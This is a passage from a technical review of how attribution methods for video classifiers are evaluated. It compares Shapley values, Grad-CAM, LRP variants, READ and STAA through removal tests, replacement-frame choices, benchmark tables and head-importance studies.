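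On TSN, which mostly adds up its frames, the Shapley values had a correlation of 0.85 with integrated gradients and 0.89 with Grad-CAM. On TRN, which also relates frames to one another, the correlations were only 0.60 and 0.56. Video transformers relate frames to one another too, so their correlations may well be closer to TRN's.

On average, four of the eight frames lowered TRN's score for the correct class, and the model could do without six of them and remain as accurate. This is partly because the frames were ranked using the correct answer, so discarding low-ranked frames favours that answer. Discarding four frames this way raised accuracy by 20% with Shapley values, 8% with Grad-CAM and 7% with integrated gradients. But Shapley values had an advantage because they are calculated by leaving frames out.

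Price and Damen acknowledge that their method treats similar frames independently. A simple precaution is to group near-identical neighbouring frames and remove each group as a whole. In the example above, removing frames 1 and 2 together gives a leave-one-out score of 3, compared with 1 for frame 3.

### What to put in place of a removed frame

When a test removes part of a video, the model usually needs something in its place, and the replacement can change the motion as well as the content. For example, if a dot moves one step per frame through positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the test removes the third frame, the frame that replaces it can change how the dot moves.

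| Replacement | Positions of the dot | Effect on the motion | Compared with training clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey frame | 1, 2, none, 4 | The dot vanishes and returns, and the picture flashes | Very unusual |
| Blurred frame | 1, 2, 3 (faint), 4 | Mostly survives | Resembles a loss of focus |
| Copy of the previous frame | 1, 2, 2, 4 | The dot stops, then jumps | Resembles a stuttering video |
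| Frame dropped | 1, 2, 4 | The dot seems to speed up | Natural frames, unusual timing |

Grey fill removes the frame's content but adds an abrupt change before and after it. A model that is sensitive to motion may react to these changes, which would exaggerate the frame's importance. Blur can understate the frame's importance because it leaves cues such as colour in place. For example, a blurred swimming pool is still a large blue area. Freezing keeps the scene and removes the motion, so it suits questions about motion, but it leaves most of the evidence in place if the model only needs the scene.

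Dropping tokens adds no artificial content, and attention can handle a shorter list of tokens. If the remaining tokens keep their original time vectors, the model still has information about the gap. Renumbering the frames would make the dot appear to speed up.

In *Interpreting video features*, Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020) looked for the part of a clip that a model depends on by searching for a short run of frames that lowers the class score as much as possible when frozen or played backward. Reversal is useful because it keeps every frame. When they reversed whole clips, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of the convolutional network I3D fell from 0.43 to 0.09 on Something-Something, but only from 0.86 to 0.80 on KTH, a small dataset of actions such as walking and boxing. A frame-removal test on KTH therefore mostly measures how the model uses appearance.

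Saha and colleagues note that a clip of someone picking up an object, played backward, shows them putting it down. The large drop on Something-Something shows that the model uses the order of frames, but some of the answers counted as wrong may correctly describe the reversed clip.

The choice of replacement can also decide which method scores best. Trędowicz and colleagues tested their method, READ, on VideoMamba both by filling the removed tokens with a constant and by dropping them. One of READ's settings controls how strongly it suppresses regions on which the model's blocks disagree. On Something-Something, weakening this suppression improved the insertion-deletion gap for patches by 6.4 on a standardised scale with the constant fill, but worsened it by 4.1 when the tokens were dropped.

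### A controlled comparison on video

READ's evaluation is one of the most thorough for video attribution, although it uses VideoMamba, which is not a transformer. It removes or restores sixteenths of the clip and ranks whole frames, patches within each frame, or all patches in the clip together. The tests cover Something-Something, Kinetics-400 and the instructional videos in COIN. They also include two controls that don't depend on the model, a random map and "Centre", which always highlights the middle of the picture.

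The table gives results for the small VideoMamba. The first four columns are insertion-deletion gaps, where higher is better. The last two, measured on Something-Something, are the share of frames whose peak fell on an annotated hand or object and the correlation between the maps for the two most likely classes. MambaLRP is the LRP variant for state-space models discussed earlier.

| Method | Frames, Something-Something | Frames, Kinetics | Frames, COIN | All patches, Something-Something | Peak in a box | Correlation with second class |
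|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 0.474 | 90% | 0.70 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 0.390 | 81% | 0.45 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 0.302 | 66% | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 0.217 | 70% | 0.32 |
| Centre | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 70% | 1.00 |
| Random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | −0.031 | 44% | 1.00 |

A random map scores slightly below zero because both curves stop at 14/16, which leaves on average 1/16 more of the clip visible during deletion than during insertion. The controls are therefore a better baseline than zero.

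MambaLRP led on patches and in the pointing game, while READ led on frames for Kinetics and COIN, though by only 0.005 on Kinetics. With the smallest VideoMamba, MambaLRP also led on frames for both datasets. Across 54 combinations of dataset, model size, level and type of removal, a rank test found no significant difference between the two methods. Integrated gradients distinguished the two classes best but did much worse in the removal tests. All four methods passed the weight-randomisation test, so it didn't help to choose among them.

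As in *HiLRP*'s tests on images, a fixed spot in the middle does well on localisation. Centre matches integrated gradients in the pointing game.

COIN also has annotations of when each step of a procedure happens. READ's most relevant frame fell inside an annotated step in 53% of clips, compared with 44% for random maps, 18% for Layer-CAM and 7% for Centre. Centre is flat over time, so its peak probably defaults to the first frame, which seldom belongs to a step. Layer-CAM's peak was on the first frame in 72% of COIN clips, so its low score may reflect a bias towards the start of the clip more than a failure to locate the steps.

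The protocol could be used unchanged on a video transformer, but MambaLRP's success doesn't imply similar results there, because its rules apply to different layers.

### An early test on TimeSformer

*STAA* (2024) tested a video transformer, TimeSformer. It explained the model's predictions on 12,000 Kinetics-400 clips using attention weights from the last block, and compared the results with those of two general-purpose methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates Shapley values, here for eight time segments, and LIME fits a simple model to the effects of random masks.

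Its faithfulness score masks the 70% of regions that a map marks as most important. With $f$ for the rescaled prediction, $x_i$ for a clip and $s_i$ for the masked regions, the printed formula is

$$1 - \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|f(x_i) - f(x_i \setminus s_i)\big| .$$

If masking leaves every prediction unchanged, the formula gives 1, the best possible score. In the accompanying text, however, a score near 1 means masking changed the prediction a lot. The refined version of *STAA* scored 0.844, SHAP 0.769, LIME 0.525 and the raw attention weights 0.190. If the formula is right and the text wrong, this ranking is reversed.

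A second score measures whether masking a larger share of the clip changes the prediction more. It was 0.850 for refined *STAA*, −0.535 for SHAP and −0.411 for LIME. Masking 90% of a clip usually changes the prediction more than masking 10%, whatever the masking order, so a random map might also score well, but the comparison didn't include one. The study also ran LIME on an image transformer that classified single frames, so LIME's maps didn't explain TimeSformer. The study shows that reading out attention is fast, at 0.16 seconds per clip compared with 5.59 for SHAP and 46.83 for LIME. It is weak evidence that the maps are faithful, and it didn't test LRP or any gradient method.

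### How far rankings carry over between models

There is little evidence on video transformers, and choosing a method because it did well on another network is risky. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested this for images by comparing 13 methods on a convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images. The methods' rankings by the pointing game had an average correlation of 0.35 between networks, and only 0.17 between the convolutional ResNet-50 and the softmax-free EfficientViT-B2.

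Grad-CAM's peak fell in the object's box in 98% of images on ResNet-50, 93% on ViT-B/16 and 100% on Swin-B, but in only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, which is below the 61% expected from a random point. The score on Swin-B overstates how closely the map matched the object, because only 51% of the map lay within the object's exact outline, compared with 18% for a random map.

AttnLRP could run only on ViT-B/16, because its software has no rules for the other designs' attention. It scored 83% in the pointing game, behind Grad-CAM at 93% and LIME at 87%, and ahead of attention rollout at 64%. The benchmark converts every map to absolute values, so evidence against a class counts as evidence for it. This may put signed methods such as AttnLRP at a disadvantage.

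Faithfulness Correlation did not separate the methods (p = 0.57), which agrees with *HiLRP*. Each trial changed only 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, which probably had little effect on the model's output. This is a flaw in the score as people usually run it, so tests that remove more pixels may still be informative.

The results of a removal test also depend on the test images. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed patches from images given to vision transformers and reported the same kind of gap as above. On ImageNet, LRP scored 0.340 and attention rollout 0.269. On pictures containing two classes, LRP rose to 0.403 and rollout fell to 0.148. Rollout produces the same map for every class, which does little harm when there is only one object to find. A removal test on ordinary action clips could miss this weakness, so clips with two different actions side by side would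 be a harder test.

Comparisons between models need a further correction, because a more confident model's score can drop by more. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested transformer attribution on image transformers with many of their weights removed. In two of these models, the insertion area exceeded a random map's by 0.05 and 0.03 more than it did in the original model. Dividing the insertion area by each model's confidence in the intact image made it fall instead. A comparison between models such as TimeSformer and ViViT should report the insertion area with and without this division.

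### Adding up the relevance of attention heads

LRP can also assign relevance to attention heads, and these scores can be added up to estimate how much a group of heads contributed. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, give a reason to be cautious about such sums. They studied four video transformers, V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2, with 384 heads each. In each of 3,000 trials per task, they disabled a random quarter of the heads by replacing their outputs with an average, then retrained a linear classifier on the model's features. They measured a head's importance as the average loss of accuracy across the trials in which it was disabled.

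On ten Something-Something classes, disabling the quarter of V-JEPA's heads with the highest individual importance scores lowered accuracy by 34.3 percentage points. Disabling the quarter that attends over the shortest spatial distances lowered it by 43.6 points, so ranking heads individually did not identify the more important group. Redundancy among heads causes the same problem here as redundancy among frames. A random trial disables only about 24 of the 96 local heads, and the others can presumably make up for much of the loss.

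Yang and colleagues did not test LRP, and relevance is a share of one score rather than an average loss of accuracy. But conservation fixes only the total relevance over a whole layer, including what passes through the residual connection. It doesn't guarantee that disabling a group of heads with 30% of the relevance would lower the score by 30%, so one has to disable the group and measure the change.

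The study also bears on CP-LRP's fixed attention weights. Yang and colleagues recovered 56% of the lost accuracy when they gave the spatially local heads a fixed attention pattern, the same for every video, and 75% when they did this for the heads with the shortest range in time. Much of what these heads do apparently doesn't depend on comparing queries with keys in each clip, so CP-LRP may lose less for them than its design suggests. For the top-ranked heads, however, a fixed pattern recovered only 27%.

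### Whether unreliable tests can still rule out bad maps

These tests may be no more trustworthy than the maps. A score may fall because the model has lost its evidence or because the altered clip is too unusual for the model. The choice of fill can also reverse a result, as it did for READ. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion ranked methods differently from deletion and tended to favour broad maps, and it advises against using insertion alone. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion, so high scores on those two tests are expected. The paper therefore also reports other removal tests and the maps' overlap with object outlines.

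Because the tests have different faults, a map that fails several of them is probably bad. Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2 did worse than a random point in the box test and scored close to random against exact outlines. Layer-CAM's frame rankings on COIN had a small insertion-deletion gap, rarely peaked in an annotated step, and usually peaked on the first frame. One can reject these maps for those uses without knowing which test is best. But the tests are much more useful for finding failures than for ranking the methods that pass, so the same kind of evidence could not show whether READ or MambaLRP is better.

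This only works if the tests are different. Insertion and removing the least relevant regions first count as one test, and deletion and insertion with the same grey fill share any flaws in the fill. For a video transformer, it would be more informative to repeat one removal test with blur, which keeps most of the motion, and with freezing, which removes it, and then to explain a second class.

The controls also need to suit video. Centre and random maps are easy to beat on action clips, where the moving parts usually matter. A map of how much each patch moves, calculated from the clip alone, would be a stricter control. If an LRP map can't beat it in a removal test, the test provides no evidence that the LRP map reflects anything beyond movement.
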